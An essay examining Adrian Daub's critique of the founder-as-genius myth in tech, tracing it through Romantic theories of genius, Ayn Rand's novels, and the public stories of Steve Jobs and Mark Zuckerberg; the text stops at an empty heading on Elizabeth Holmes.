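# Adrian Daub's critique of the founder-as-genius myth in tech culture

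## The book and the older idea of genius

Adrian Daub, a professor of comparative literature and German studies at Stanford University, argues in *What Tech Calls Thinking* (2020) that the ideas the technology industry presents as new are mostly old ones whose origins its leaders have forgotten or never knew. One of these ideas is genius. Journalists, investors and often founders themselves explain a tech company's success by its founder's exceptional mind. Daub traces this belief, the founder-as-genius myth, above all to Ayn Rand, the Russian-born American novelist whose heroes are architects, inventors and industrialists. But European writers had been working out what a genius is, and what other people owe one, since the middle of the eighteenth century, long before Rand.

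### Daub and his book

Daub studies the nineteenth century, particularly the overlap between its literature, music and philosophy, according to Macmillan's page for his book *What Tech Calls Thinking*. The journalist Annika Brockschmidt, interviewing him for *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Straight White American Jesus*, introduced him as the person to ask about the Romantic poet Novalis or the composer Richard Wagner, and equally about the sexual politics of the modern right. He also directs Stanford's institute for gender research. His second book on the tech industry, *What Tech Calls Governing*, came out in 2026. It builds on the first, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New book takes on the dominance of Silicon Valley billionaires* (2026).

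Daub got the subject from his students. He told Brockschmidt that around 2012 and 2013, some of the cleverest of them began taking jobs in tech. He was shocked that they went in order to do good, though the money did not surprise him, since it is hard to live in the region on less. He wanted to know how people he had taught to read critically could find the industry's account of itself so convincing. By the time he was writing, in 2018 and 2019, many of the same students had worked in the companies and come back disillusioned, and they told him whom to read and whom to watch. The book does not present their accounts as interviews.

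The 160-page book came out in October 2020, with a German translation a month later. City Journal's *Big Tech's Big Ideas* (2020), a hostile review from a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, lists the "cult of genius" among the subjects of its seven chapters. Daub looks for the origins of the industry's favourite words. He traces "disruption" to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who called capitalism a process of creative destruction. He traces the admiration for founders who leave university to Timothy Leary, the psychologist who told the young of the 1960s to drop out, and the slogan about failing better to Samuel Beckett. He objects that these ideas let the powerful "make distinctions without difference", in a sentence City Journal quotes, but he does not claim that they are false. His example in the introduction is that a taxi company and Uber both lose money, yet the public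 has learned to regard the two losses as different events.

### Why the title says "calls"

The title is partly a joke about Martin Heidegger, whose lectures *Was heißt Denken?* are usually known in English as *What Is Called Thinking?* Daub told Brockschmidt that he was probably the only person who really enjoyed the joke. He also had a serious reason for the word "calls." An editor had suggested an intellectual history of Silicon Valley, but Daub thought nobody could write one, because an intellectual history credits its subjects with having read someone and done something with the ideas. The people he had in mind, he said, had picked up "like, a third of this book while on a Peloton" and kept the buzzwords. He set out to describe how they perform this as thinking.

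This is slightly at odds with the book's first sentence, which describes "a book about the history of ideas" in a place that pretends its ideas have no history. Both can be true if the history belongs to the words and not to the people who now use them. The term "disruption" has a history even if the founder who uses it has never read Schumpeter.

Daub studies how the industry presents itself to outsiders, through the magazine spread about a new app, the founder's profile and the item on the local news. "This is not a book of sociology," he said on the radio programme Philosophy Talk's *The Rhetoric of Big Tech* (2021), adding that he had not asked ordinary Google employees what they thought. In the introduction he concedes a risk in this approach, which is that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Steve Jobs embody how the industry talks to outsiders but may not embody how it understands itself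 at all. Reporters who need heroes and villains for a rather undramatic business are glad to have such figures. Daub calls the effect on the public imaginative capture, after regulatory capture, in which a company gets control of the agency meant to police it. In imaginative capture, the companies have changed the values by which the public judges them, so that a job at Twitter does not seem the same kind of thing as a job at BP.

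Daub's choice of subject limits what his evidence can prove. A magazine profile shows how a founder appears in public, but it is poor evidence of what the founder believes, let alone what the founder has read. The programmer Tom MacWright (2021), who gave up on the book partway through, found it maddening that Daub seemed to him to claim both that tech people do not read these writers and that they are heavily influenced by them. The two claims do not quite contradict each other, since a catchphrase can spread among people who have not read the book it came from. But someone has to pass it on, and a resemblance between a founder's slogan and a novelist's doctrine does not show who did. MacWright is right that Daub needs to explain how the ideas reached founders as well as point out the resemblance.

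### What the Romantics meant by genius

For the Romans, a genius was a guardian spirit that accompanied a man from birth. English writers of the early eighteenth century mostly used the word for a natural bent that a person had, such as a genius for figures. By the early nineteenth century, a person could be a genius. The Romantic genius has an inborn gift, creates new rules instead of following existing ones, works alone, and is misunderstood by contemporaries. These four features are useful to keep in mind when reading about founders, though the list is not Daub's own.

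The poet Edward Young argued that genius is inborn in *Conjectures on Original Composition* (1759), an essay written as a letter to the novelist Samuel Richardson. Young was in his seventies and not a Romantic himself, but the essay was translated into German almost at once, and the young writers of the following decades built on it. He wrote that an original work is like a plant, which "rises spontaneously from the vital root of genius; it grows, it is not made", while an imitation is manufactured by labour from other people's materials. On this view, learning can do little for a genius. Young supposed that many geniuses had lived who could neither read nor write, and he compared rules to crutches, which help the lame but hinder the strong.

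Immanuel Kant defined the idea precisely in section 46 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790): "Genius is the talent (natural gift) that gives the rule to art." He reasoned that art needs rules, because a thing made without any would be an accident, but that no rule can determine in advance what will be beautiful. The rule must therefore come from nature, acting through the artist's inborn disposition. This makes originality the first property of genius for Kant. But because nonsense can also be original, the work must also be exemplary, a standard by which others can judge and from which they can learn. The genius cannot explain how the work came about or teach anyone to repeat it.

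Kant's last condition makes it hard to call a founder a genius, because he confined genius to fine art and expressly excluded science. His example, in the next section, is Isaac Newton, who could show every step from the elements of geometry to his greatest discoveries, so that a diligent student could follow them all. Homer could not have shown anyone how his ideas arose. Kant meant no insult to Newton, since scientific knowledge can keep growing and be useful to everyone, but he thought a great scientist differs from a hard-working pupil only in degree. By this test, a product that engineers can document and a rival can copy is not a work of genius, however much money it makes. Kant also wanted taste to discipline genius, and where the two conflict he would rather sacrifice some of the genius. In popular use, the idea of genius still includes the freedom to make one's own rules, but without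 most of Kant's restrictions.

Thomas Carlyle, the Scottish essayist, extended the idea of genius beyond the arts. In lectures he gave in London in May 1840, published the next year as *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*, he treated Shakespeare and Dante alongside Muhammad, Luther, Cromwell and Napoleon. He said world history is "at bottom the History of the Great Men who have worked here". He answered the objection that the times produce the man by comparing ordinary times, and everyone else living in them, to dry fuel, and the great man to the lightning that sets it alight. Three years after the lectures, in *Past and Present*, he addressed England's factory owners as "Captains of Industry", a phrase that has lasted longer than most of his others. He despised owners who merely made money and wanted them to take lasting responsibility for their workers, as a lord did for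 his followers, but he had made it possible to count a businessman among the heroes.

Daub attacks the idea of the solitary genius in a passage that MacWright quotes. He asks whether anyone has ever looked at a railway line and wondered about "the one genius who decided to build a bridge over this valley". He expects the answer to be no, because a railway bridge is plainly the work of surveyors, engineers, labourers and whoever paid them. MacWright replies with *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the official who imposed bridges, roads and tunnels on New York. This is a fair objection to Daub's wording, since one man did decide, but it does less damage to his argument because Caro's book is about power, which does not require a special gift for bridges. Moses got his way through his hold on public authorities and their toll revenue, and engineers such as Othmar Ammann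 designed the bridges.

If a work of genius brings its own rule with it, contemporaries who judge by the old rules will almost inevitably misunderstand it. William Wordsworth wrote in 1815 that every great and original author has the task of "creating the taste by which he is to be enjoyed". Carlyle pictured the man of letters in a squalid garret, ruling after his death over nations that might not have given him bread while he lived. More harshly, he called disbelief in great men the saddest proof of one's own littleness. A reader who accepts this will count criticism of a supposed genius only against the critic. That reasoning is faulty, because even if every genius were misunderstood, most misunderstood people would not be geniuses, and some would simply be wrong.

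Köhne (2020), in *Der Kult des Genies in Geisteswissenschaften und Literaturen*, a study of the German cult of genius around 1900, points out that turning a person of ordinary gifts into a "great man of history", and then into a genius, requires both an argument and a rhetoric. Humanities scholars supplied both between about 1880 and 1930, when genius became a research subject of its own. The magazine profiles Daub discusses help turn founders into geniuses in a similar way.

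### From Wordsworth to Silicon Valley

Melling's doctoral dissertation at Simon Fraser University, *Recursive Romanticism* (2025), makes the fullest case that the Romantic figure of the genius has returned in California. Melling argues that Silicon Valley, despite its talk of innovation, revives Romanticism, including the idea of "individualized genius". The best example is Apple's first logo, which the company's third founder, Ronald Wayne, drew in 1976 while Steve Jobs watched and criticised. It shows Newton with his apple, framed by a line from Wordsworth's *The Prelude* about a mind "voyaging through strange seas of thought – alone". Kant had used Newton as an example of someone who was not a genius, but Wordsworth and later Apple treated him as the model of one.

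Apple's advertising firm had replaced the logo with the bitten apple by the launch of the Apple II in 1977, so Melling treats it as a symptom of ideas already in circulation. Other evidence includes the name Xanadu, which the computer pioneer Ted Nelson gave his system of linked documents in the 1960s, after the palace in Coleridge's "Kubla Khan". To connect the poets to the programmers, Melling relies on historians of computing, chiefly Fred Turner, who traced the connection through the Californian counterculture and heard an echo of Emerson and Whitman in that movement. Melling also draws on Thomas Streeter, who has written on the Romantic individualism of the personal computer. The hero changes over the course of Melling's account. The early promise was that customers with the right machine could join Newton on the voyage, but by the 2020s, Melling suggests, the Romantic individual looks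 more like the billionaire who sells the machine.

The weak point of the case is the word "Romantic", as Melling recognizes. The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy complained in 1924 that the term had come to mean so many things that it meant nothing, and under so broad a definition, calling Apple Romantic tells us little. A narrow definition, such as a longing for unity, leaves out the Romantics' equal devotion to the individual. Melling responds by defining Romanticism partly by its habit of returning in altered form. This is ingenious but makes the thesis very hard to refute, since any difference between Wordsworth and a software company can count as another alteration. The direct borrowings, Newton on the logo and Xanadu, are easier to defend than the general likeness.

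Melling lists *What Tech Calls Thinking* in the bibliography but relies on Turner, Streeter and other historians for the account of how Romantic ideas reached the Valley. Daub draws on Turner too. On Philosophy Talk, he credited Turner with finding that Northern California's counterculture distrusted the government far more than it distrusted corporations. But the precursors Daub names are mostly American and mostly more recent than Wordsworth. In the introduction he points to the revival meeting, the infomercial and the Protestant doctrine of predestination, which holds that God has chosen the saved in advance. On the radio he gave Leary and Rand as examples of thinkers whom the industry has bent to its purposes. *The Shallowness of What Tech Calls Thinking* (Current Affairs, 2021), in discussing his chapter on genius, describes men like Musk as marketing themselves as "romantic visionaries",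 but the phrase is the reviewer's. According to the same reviewer, Daub begins his discussion of genius with Ayn Rand's lasting influence.

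## Ayn Rand's heroes as a model for founders

Ayn Rand grew up in St Petersburg, where her father kept a pharmacy until the Bolsheviks nationalized it. She came to the United States in 1926, found work in Hollywood, and became famous for her novels *The Fountainhead* (1943) and *Atlas Shrugged* (1957). She called her philosophy Objectivism, and once summarized its positions on metaphysics, epistemology, ethics, and politics as objective reality, reason, self-interest, and capitalism. The last two matter most for founders. Rand held that a person's own happiness is the proper purpose of life, that living for the sake of others is a vice, and that government should do little beyond protecting people from force and fraud. She also held that a good egoist never cheats or coerces anyone and deals with others only by trade.

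*The Fountainhead* follows Howard Roark, an architect whose school expels him for refusing to design in historical styles. He turns down commissions that require compromise, and when the clients run out he takes a job in a granite quarry. His classmate Peter Keating rises by giving people what they already like. Roark secretly designs a public housing project for Keating on the condition that nobody alters the design. Other architects alter it anyway, so Roark dynamites the building. At his trial he argues that humanity is divided into creators and parasites, and the jury acquits him.

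In *Atlas Shrugged* the creators are industrialists. Dagny Taggart keeps a transcontinental railway running while her brother James, its president, collects favours in Washington. She risks building a new line with Rearden Metal, an alloy that the steelmaker Hank Rearden spent ten years developing and that government scientists disparage. The line succeeds, and officials respond with decrees that ruin the people behind it. The country's most able producers keep disappearing because John Galt has persuaded them to go on strike. Galt is an engineer who abandoned a revolutionary motor when the factory where he worked began paying people according to need. The strikers wait in a hidden valley in Colorado while the economy collapses without them.

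### What Rand adds to the Romantic genius

Roark works alone, follows his own rules and baffles his contemporaries, much like the Romantic genius. Rand was aware of this source and called her own fiction Romantic. *Ayn Rand and Silicon Valley*, a Metro Silicon Valley article centered on the scholar Lisa Duggan's critical study *Mean Girl*, traces Rand's ideal types to Victor Hugo.

Rand's main change was to treat the businessman as a creator in the full sense. Kant had excluded even Newton from that category, and Carlyle included factory owners only if they took lasting responsibility for their workers. Rand's Rearden owes his workers only a wage, and his profit carries no stigma because it measures what his invention is worth to the people who buy it. Duggan describes the type as "the individual genius entrepreneur", who should be free to pursue a vision without interference from regulators,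 organized workers or social inferiors.

Rand also made mediocre people into enemies. Wordsworth's public was slow and had to learn a new taste, but Rand's villains often recognize greatness and hate it. This is partly because she believed that people form their own characters by choosing whether to think, so a mediocre person in her novels has usually shirked an effort. Her heroes fit this theory poorly, since they tend to be brilliant from childhood. A founder who adopts Rand's view of mediocre people can treat a regulator or a union organizer as someone who resents achievement, without asking whether the complaint is true.

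Daub said on Philosophy Talk that the tech industry had given Rand an "almost countercultural sheen" more than it had misunderstood her. He said that a "flip flop" veneer from Northern California makes her appealing to people who would run from her if they heard about her from Paul Ryan, the Republican politician who gave her books to his interns. Rand herself loathed hippies. In a 1969 essay, she contrasted the Apollo moon launch, which she saw as a triumph of reason, with the mud of Woodstock.

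Fred Turner's distinction between two countercultures, in the interview *Don't Be Evil* (2017), makes the combination less strange. The New Left engaged in politics to change politics, while the communalists gave up on politics and looked to small communities, shared consciousness and good tools. Because the communalists had already turned away from the state, Rand's contempt for it was no obstacle to them.

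The communalists' handbook was the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and books that Stewart Brand launched in 1968. Daub finds its ethic of self-renewal and self-reliance "fairly simpatico with what Rand was selling". MacWright mocks this phrase, objecting that the comparison works only for someone who thinks Rand invented self-reliance. She did not, since Emerson published his essay "Self-Reliance" in 1841. But the *Catalog* is a better example than MacWright allows. In *Ayn Rand and the Hippies*, Gelfond finds Rand in Whole Earth publications as early as 1969, and quotes Brand's praise of *Atlas Shrugged* as "the only fiction alive" that lets a reader identify gleefully with action on an industrial scale.

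Brand read Rand and liked her, but it is less clear that she made him an individualist. She probably gave him a grander version of something he already believed. The New Republic quotes a diary entry from 1957, the year *Atlas Shrugged* came out, in which the teenage Brand resolved that if war came with the Soviet Union, he would not fight for America or for home. Brand has since called the Catalog "very libertarian", according to a New Yorker article reposted on Seenthis as *The Complicated Legacy of Stewart Brand's "Whole Earth Catalog"*.

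Two British media theorists, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, described the mixture 25 years before Daub in an essay called "The Californian Ideology" (1995). A review on the website of Stanford's Clayman Institute, which Daub directs, lists its ingredients: the New Left's hope for direct democracy online, a free market as Rand imagined it, and Marshall McLuhan's belief that media technology determines how people think. Barbrook and Cameron also pointed out that the ideology left out the enormous public spending that created the internet. Daub never mentions the essay, although his book is about people who use ideas without knowing where they came from. The reviewer generously supposes that the essay's insights were widely known by 2020.

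Daub adds to Barbrook and Cameron's account by describing how founders pose as rebels. What Works' *Rethinking Our Tech Mythology* quotes him as writing that the genius aesthetic relies on a "purely gestural kind of courage", and on "hyping everyday things into grand acts of nonconformism and even resistance". He gave a good example on the radio, though not in those words. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $181 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them go on treating drivers as independent contractors. Daub said they cast themselves as David, and the Goliath was a bunch of taxi drivers. Roark loses his career for years, and nearly his freedom, because he refuses to conform. Uber and Lyft risked some money on a campaign to keep their labour costs down, which is normal for a company and takes no particular bravery.

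### Superheroes and a rat

Daub also sees Rand's ideas in two films that Brad Bird directed for Pixar, the animation studio that Steve Jobs controlled until Disney bought it in 2006. In *The Incredibles* (2004), lawsuits and public resentment have driven superheroes into hiding, and the father of a superhero family is miserable working in insurance. Current Affairs, reporting Daub's discussion, quotes the father's complaint that people "keep finding new ways to celebrate mediocrity". In *Ratatouille* (2007), a rat with an extraordinary palate becomes a great chef in Paris.

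Critics have linked Brad Bird's films to Ayn Rand since at least 2007, when Sanchez (2007) discussed *Ratatouille* alongside Rand the week after it opened. By the time of Bird's *Tomorrowland*, reviewers were commonly using the words "Randian" or "Rand-ish" (Slate, 2015). *Brad Bird, Ayn Rand and Frustration* (Mayerson, 2015) notes that Slate's writer thought Bird owed more to Walt Disney. Bird has read Rand, and Sanchez recalled him saying that he had once been "into her", but he rejects the label. "Me being the Ayn Rand guy is a lazy piece of criticism," he said in Den of Geek's *Brad Bird Responds to Critics of Incredibles and Tomorrowland*.

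The plots partly support him. The resentful crowd in *The Incredibles* could have come from *Atlas Shrugged*, but the heroes spend their time rescuing strangers for nothing, which is not how Rand wanted anyone to live. The villain, Syndrome, has no inborn powers. He is a self-made inventor who got rich selling weapons, and his career is the closest in the film to a tech founder's. In *Ratatouille* the rat can cook in a restaurant only by steering a clumsy kitchen boy, and his whole colony helps to cook the decisive meal. Both films share Rand's belief that a few people have exceptional gifts and that others hold them back. The first half of that belief is the Romantic idea of genius, and MacWright is right that Rand did not create it.

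The Pixar passage also drew a charge of double standards. According to City Journal, Daub dismisses a director's interest in Rand as an "irritable mental gesture" (a phrase the critic Lionel Trilling used of American conservatives in 1950), yet cites Martin Heidegger approvingly and borrows his title from him without mentioning that he was a Nazi. The omission is odd in a book about where ideas come from. Heidegger joined the party in 1933 and, as rector of Freiburg University, worked to align it with the new regime. But his politics have no bearing on whether Rand influenced Pixar. The description from the book's publisher, Macmillan, also lists Heidegger with Rand among the unacknowledged sources of the Valley's supposedly radical thinking, so Daub is hardly using him just as an authority.

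MacWright also complains, and this is harder to answer, that Daub calls it appropriation when outsiders borrow ideas the way scholars do when they cite. Daub objects that the designer David Kelley mentions Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs in a talk without citing Maslow, and assumes Kelley has misused the idea. MacWright thinks the reference makes sense. Academics, too, cite books they have not finished. If quoting someone for effect is a fault, Daub is also guilty of it in his Heidegger joke.

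### Who built the bridge?

Daub's question about the one genius behind a railway bridge targets Rand, who wanted readers to wonder about that person. In *Atlas Shrugged*, Rearden himself designs a bridge of Rearden Metal, and Dagny Taggart decides to build it. Her ancestor Nathaniel Taggart founded the railway through his own will and other people's voluntary investments, and threw a man down the stairs for offering him a government loan. *From Ocean to Ocean* (2001), from the Atlas Society, an organization that promotes Rand's ideas, considers a transcontinental railway a fitting source for the family's fortune because railways represent American enterprise on its largest scale.

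The first real transcontinental railway, finished in 1869, is a poor fit for *Atlas Shrugged*. Congress lent the builders government bonds for every mile of track and gave them land along the route. Ten thousand or more Chinese labourers did most of the work through the Sierra Nevada. People still credit the railway to a genius. In *The "Crazy" Railroad Genius Who Changed the Face of America*, Dwyer (2025) gives that title to Theodore Judah, the engineer who surveyed the route over the mountains, but grants that many people were responsible for its success. Daub underestimated how readily the public will credit a genius, even for railways. But Judah died in 1863, the year construction began, and others finished the line.

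Rearden's bridge design combines a truss with an arch, and iskeen, in *Ayn Rand Imagines a Bridge*, compares it to the Eads Bridge at St Louis, which opened in 1874 as the first major bridge built mainly of steel. The bridge is named after James Eads, who conceived it and pushed it through despite considerable expert doubt. But he had never built a bridge before, so he relied on trained engineers for the calculations, and more than a dozen workers died of decompression sickness while sinking its piers.

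MacWright's counterexample, Robert Moses, can claim credit for deciding what was built, though he didn't design it. Without him, several of New York's bridges would have been built much later or never. But he could not decide alone. In 1939 the War Department refused him permission for a bridge from Brooklyn to the southern tip of Manhattan, so the city got a tunnel. Moses is still a better model for a founder than Roark, because founders often keep control of their boards, and a person who controls a company will appear in the history of everything it makes, whether or not the ideas were good.

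It may be true that a bridge would not exist without the man who ordered it, but the same may be true of its engineers, its labourers and the taxpayers who lent the money. Since many people can be indispensable to the same thing, being indispensable does not determine anyone's share of the credit. In Galt's radio speech, Rand answers that the inventor at the top of a pyramid of ability gives far more to those below than they give back, because a labourer would produce very little without the invention. That is a reasonable point about inventions, but inventors also depend on earlier work. Roark concedes in his courtroom speech that each creator inherits the products of earlier minds, the wheel before the cart and the cart before the car. He insists only that an individual always takes the next step. To apply this to a company with thousands of engineers, somebody would have to show that the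 individual was the founder.

### Have founders read her?

MacWright accuses Daub of giving little evidence of direct influence. For Rand, at least, there is evidence, though most of it comes from writers other than Daub. In *Ayn Rand and Silicon Valley*, Crawford, himself an entrepreneur and Objectivist, says that the venture capitalist Fred Wilson recommends *Atlas Shrugged* and that another, Brad Feld, is a fan. He also says that Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick's attacks on taxi regulation had people talking about Rand's influence on him. Crawford's explanation is that the Valley admires productive makers with a creative vision, and Roark is exactly that. The evidence on Steve Jobs is much thinner. Metro Silicon Valley lists him among Rand's admirers, but quotes only his partner Steve Wozniak's recollection that *Atlas Shrugged* "might have been" among the books Jobs read when young.

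In August 2024, the conservative writer Tanner Greer asked on X what belonged in the "vague tech canon". Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, answered with 43 sources that he thought covered the major ideas influential in Silicon Valley, which he distinguished from books people ought to read. Collison's list, which Greer reproduces in The Scholar's Stage's *The Silicon Valley Canon*, includes *Atlas Shrugged* and the *Whole Earth Catalog*. It also includes *The Power Broker*, which MacWright accuses Daub of not having read.

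The list supports Daub's choice of Rand, but she is one author among many. It includes many biographies, among them lives of John D. Rockefeller, Theodore Roosevelt and Elon Musk, and Greer sees an implicit "great man" theory of history behind it. The political scientist Henry Farrell calls these histories "Carlylian" in *Silicon Valley's Reading List Reveals Its Political Ambitions*, published in Programmable Mutter. A founder could get the whole idea of the heroic individual from them without reading Rand's novels. Farrell also warns against inferring people's beliefs from their bookshelves. He argues that many people in tech read James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* as an attack on government overreach, when Scott was attacking the engineer's urge to clear the ground and start again. He adds that nobody knows which of the listed books Musk has read.

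Greer thinks technologists read a great deal, but he admits that some consume just enough reviews and podcasts to pass as having read a book. The Nation (2026) goes further and argues that tech's leaders are deeply anti-intellectual and think they have nothing left to learn. Farrell offers a way to reconcile these views in Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley is an aristocratic culture*. Investors believe that a founder's personal qualities matter enormously and that they can recognize them, so ambitious young people learn to display the qualities, and the reading, that investors expect. Some love the books and others fake it, and in practice the two groups are hard to tell apart.

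Farrell's explanation adds what Daub's account was missing, a way for the ideas to reach people who have not read Rand. If investors fund applicants who sound like Roark, applicants will learn to sound like him, and they can learn it from each other. That would largely resolve the contradiction that maddened MacWright. Farrell himself calls the explanation only his best guess, and nobody seems to have tested it, for instance by comparing how funded and rejected founders talk.

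Daub could also reply that his argument doesn't need most of the influence MacWright demands. According to *Big Tech's Big Utopian Lies*, a favourable review in The American Spectator, Daub thinks that Mark Zuckerberg and his peers gave little thought to philosophy until they were important enough to need to "contextualize what they're doing". Farrell's late friend Aaron Swartz, a member of the first class of the startup programme Y Combinator, left San Francisco in 2006 partly because so few people there cared about books. If these people mostly took up the ideas after they made their money, Rand's influence cannot explain why they founded companies, but it can explain why a story about creators and resentful mediocrities was so readily available to them once they were rich. The evidence supports this claim, though it is smaller than the publisher's phrase "intellectual bedrock" suggests.

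### Heroes or villains

A founder who does know the novels may still have misread them. In The Bulwark's *Elon Musk Thinks He's an Ayn Rand Hero*, Paul Crider argues that Musk and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen resemble Rand's villains. Her heroes do not need an audience. Roark shrugs off public scorn, and Francisco d'Anconia, a copper magnate in *Atlas Shrugged*, plays the flashy playboy only as a disguise. They also swear never to live for another person "nor ask another man to live for mine", which rules out dominating people as firmly as serving them. Rand reserved special contempt for what she called the "aristocracy of pull", businessmen who get rich through friends in government. Crider includes Musk in this group because of his companies' subsidies and contracts and his spending on Donald Trump's election.

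Some of these arguments are weaker than others. Rand wrote in 1966 that opponents of government grants could accept them with a clear conscience, as partial repayment of their taxes, so taking a subsidy does not by itself make someone a looter. Crider also doubts that Musk would endure any hardship voluntarily, but Musk put most of his first fortune into Tesla and SpaceX when both were close to failing. The argument about pull is stronger, because Rand objected to using the state against competitors, and Crider reads Musk's remark that ending subsidies would "only help Tesla" as an admission of doing so.

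Crider blames Rand for some of the confusion. He writes that she taught her followers to look for heroes at the top of the economy, although she had put many of her villains there too. In *Atlas Shrugged*, running a railway is no sign of genius, since James Taggart, the president of Taggart Transcontinental, is one of the villains.

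## The life stories of Jobs, Zuckerberg and Holmes

A novelist can simply tell readers that Dagny Taggart has a great mind and her brother does not. A journalist profiling a real founder has only the company's results and the founder's life as evidence. The results might owe a lot to luck or to other people, but if the life seems unusual enough, readers will take the results as the work of an unusual mind.

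Founders need such stories too. In *The Undertakers of Silicon Valley*, an article about what happens to failed startups, Daub (2018) describes people who got rich in the Valley as "dumbstruck by their own success", which hit them early and without warning, like lightning. Carlyle had compared the great man himself to lightning, whereas Daub compares the founder's success to it. Some of these people were shy about their success, and others told themselves stories about why they deserved it. Those with the most inexplicable success also tend to fund the next startups, because founders who sold their companies for modest sums usually can't afford to. The way these funders explain their own luck therefore affects who gets funded next.

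What Works quotes Daub's complaint in the book that sudden success makes people "fixate on biographical data points that are, upon reflection, absolutely unremarkable." Reporters choose these details after they know the person succeeded. If a boy who took radios apart grows up to run a computer company, they treat his hobby as evidence of genius, but they don't profile boys with the same hobby who became radio repairmen. To find out whether taking radios apart mattered, someone would have to compare both groups.

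### Leaving university without giving it up

Daub is most interested in the decision to leave an elite university. He told Philosophy Talk that dropping out has such power because people still see it as Timothy Leary did, as an escape from institutions that might deform a person. But Leary's followers were supposed to reject a life they knew. In the startup version, Daub writes, "You could be disillusioned even before you joined the machine." In a passage that a reader quotes on Goodreads, he also observes that dropouts have usually attended only the first years of an American degree, which are a jumble of requirements and unrelated courses.

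Daub described dropping out as a revolt against one elite that is meant to "usher you as quickly as possible into another", according to *Adrian Daub and Anna Wiener on gender and power in Silicon Valley*, the Clayman Institute for Gender Research's account of the book's launch. Admission to Stanford or Harvard shows that a demanding institution wanted the founder, and leaving suggests that the founder was too good for it. The story leaves out the advantages that make the risk bearable. As The American Spectator summarizes Daub's argument, the dropouts who succeed have almost all attended elite colleges, met investors through them and had wealthy families to support them if they failed.

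Peter Thiel has since set up a programme that pays up to 20 young people a year $200,000 each to leave college and start companies. Futurism notes that many have come from Ivy League universities. Because participants apply to the programme, it is hard to call leaving college this way nonconformity.

### Steve Jobs

In *Steve Jobs, Romantic Individualism, and the Desire for Good Capitalism*, Streeter (2015) examines the tributes, books and films that followed Jobs's death in October 2011. Streeter uses "romantic individualism" to describe a set of storytelling habits in which a passionate hero, usually male, defies convention and trusts an inner voice over calculation. Earlier business celebrities did not fit this type. Thomas Edison said invention was 99 percent perspiration, and Alfred Sloan of General Motors praised the constant search for facts. The new type appeared after Vietnam and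 the failures of the 1970s had damaged public faith in planning and large corporations. Streeter thinks Jobs's story was particularly appealing after the 2008 financial crash because it portrayed a rich man who might have deserved his money.

Streeter's best example is the speech Jobs gave to Stanford's graduates in 2005. Jobs told them to follow their heart and intuition, which "somehow already know what you truly want to become", much as Emerson had urged readers of "Self-Reliance" to trust themselves. Such advice is common at graduations, but Jobs made it convincing with details about returning Coke bottles for the deposit, losing his job at Apple at 30 and having an endoscope put down his throat. Streeter compares him to Rousseau, who showed readers his flaws as a sign of his honesty.

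Jobs's speech fits Daub's account of dropouts only partly. Jobs had left Reed, a small, expensive college in Oregon, and said that its fees were eating up his working-class parents' savings. But he stayed around campus and sat in on a calligraphy class, which he credited for the Macintosh's typefaces, so his story supports taking college electives as much as dropping out. Daub's claim about family money applies better to Jobs's successors. According to Publishers Weekly, Daub writes that Jobs and Bill Gates made dropping out fashionable, and that the younger founders who followed often came from wealthy families.

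Streeter also explains how readers come to treat a biography as proof. A typical profile alternates scenes from the founder's life with the company's successes, and readers infer that one caused the other without being told. Even bad behaviour can support the story. Jobs abandoned a pregnant girlfriend and for a time denied that the child was his, which Walter Isaacson's authorized biography treats as part of a "searingly intense personality." Streeter points out that a writer could just as well treat it as a symptom of the Valley's cult of the individual. Even critics of Jobs have trouble avoiding the focus on his life. Alex Gibney's hostile 2015 documentary is more than half over before it reaches Apple's business practices and the suicides at Foxconn, which assembled iPhones in China.

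Earlier writers were less impressed. Jeffrey Young's 1988 biography credited Apple's planning to Mike Markkula, an early investor and executive, and its first machines to Steve Wozniak. In *Accidental Empires* (1992), Robert Cringely attributed the success of Silicon Valley's tycoons largely to accident. Isaacson cites both books but, according to Streeter, never acknowledges these arguments.

In 2004, Jobs suggested that Isaacson write his biography. Isaacson had written about Benjamin Franklin and was working on Albert Einstein, and he wondered, half joking, whether Jobs saw himself as next in the sequence. Schwartz's long essay on Isaacson's books, *A Bullshit Genius*, shows how seriously Isaacson came to take the idea. He ended *Steve Jobs* (2011) with a line from Apple's 1997 "Think Different" campaign about people crazy enough to think they can change the world. He then used the slogan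 to describe Einstein and, in a 2017 biography, Leonardo da Vinci. According to Current Affairs' review of Daub, Isaacson said that year that nobody in our times resembled Leonardo more than Jobs.

The comparison is circular. Isaacson took his description of genius from an advertisement for Jobs's company, applied it to Leonardo, and then found that Leonardo was like Jobs. The slogan wasn't Jobs's own. Schwartz says that Jobs at first called the campaign's copy "shit", and that the advertising firm's chairman accused Isaacson of revising history in Jobs's favour.

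Jobs's work provides better evidence of his ability, and the stories about his Coke bottles and his trip to India add nothing to it. Apple lost about $1 billion in its 1997 financial year. Jobs took charge again that year, and the company made a profit in the next. Other people contributed, including the designer Jonathan Ive, who already worked there, but Jobs was clearly unusually good at running Apple.

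### Mark Zuckerberg

Daub told Philosophy Talk that everyone knows Mark Zuckerberg dropped out of college and that the college was Harvard. Someone who thought college unimportant might not mention where he had gone. Daub said founders like Zuckerberg want the glamour of having attended Harvard and the further glamour of not having needed to finish.

Rushkoff (2019) recalls in *What If Mark Zuckerberg Had Stayed in School?* that Zuckerberg left Harvard at the end of his second year. By then, Harvard had already supplied his partners and his first customers. He started Facebook with fellow students, and it opened in February 2004 to Harvard students only. It spread first to other elite universities, where its exclusiveness was part of the appeal. Harvard therefore belongs in any explanation of Facebook's success.

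According to the prospectus for Facebook's 2012 share sale, the company issued two million shares to a firm owned by Zuckerberg's father, a dentist, in return for money he had provided as initial working capital. This supports Daub's remark that whether a student can afford to drop out depends on their family's money.

Streeter argues that Zuckerberg also inherited a role. In the early 1990s, a publicist for the browser company Netscape chose to promote it through its dishevelled programmers, especially Marc Andreessen. By the time Zuckerberg reached Harvard in 2002, the rebel founder was a decades-old formula, so a founder's casual clothes revealed little about his mind. Zuckerberg may well be sincere when he wears a hoodie or says he built Facebook because he likes building things, but Streeter notes that he is following a script either way.

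### Elizabeth Holmes

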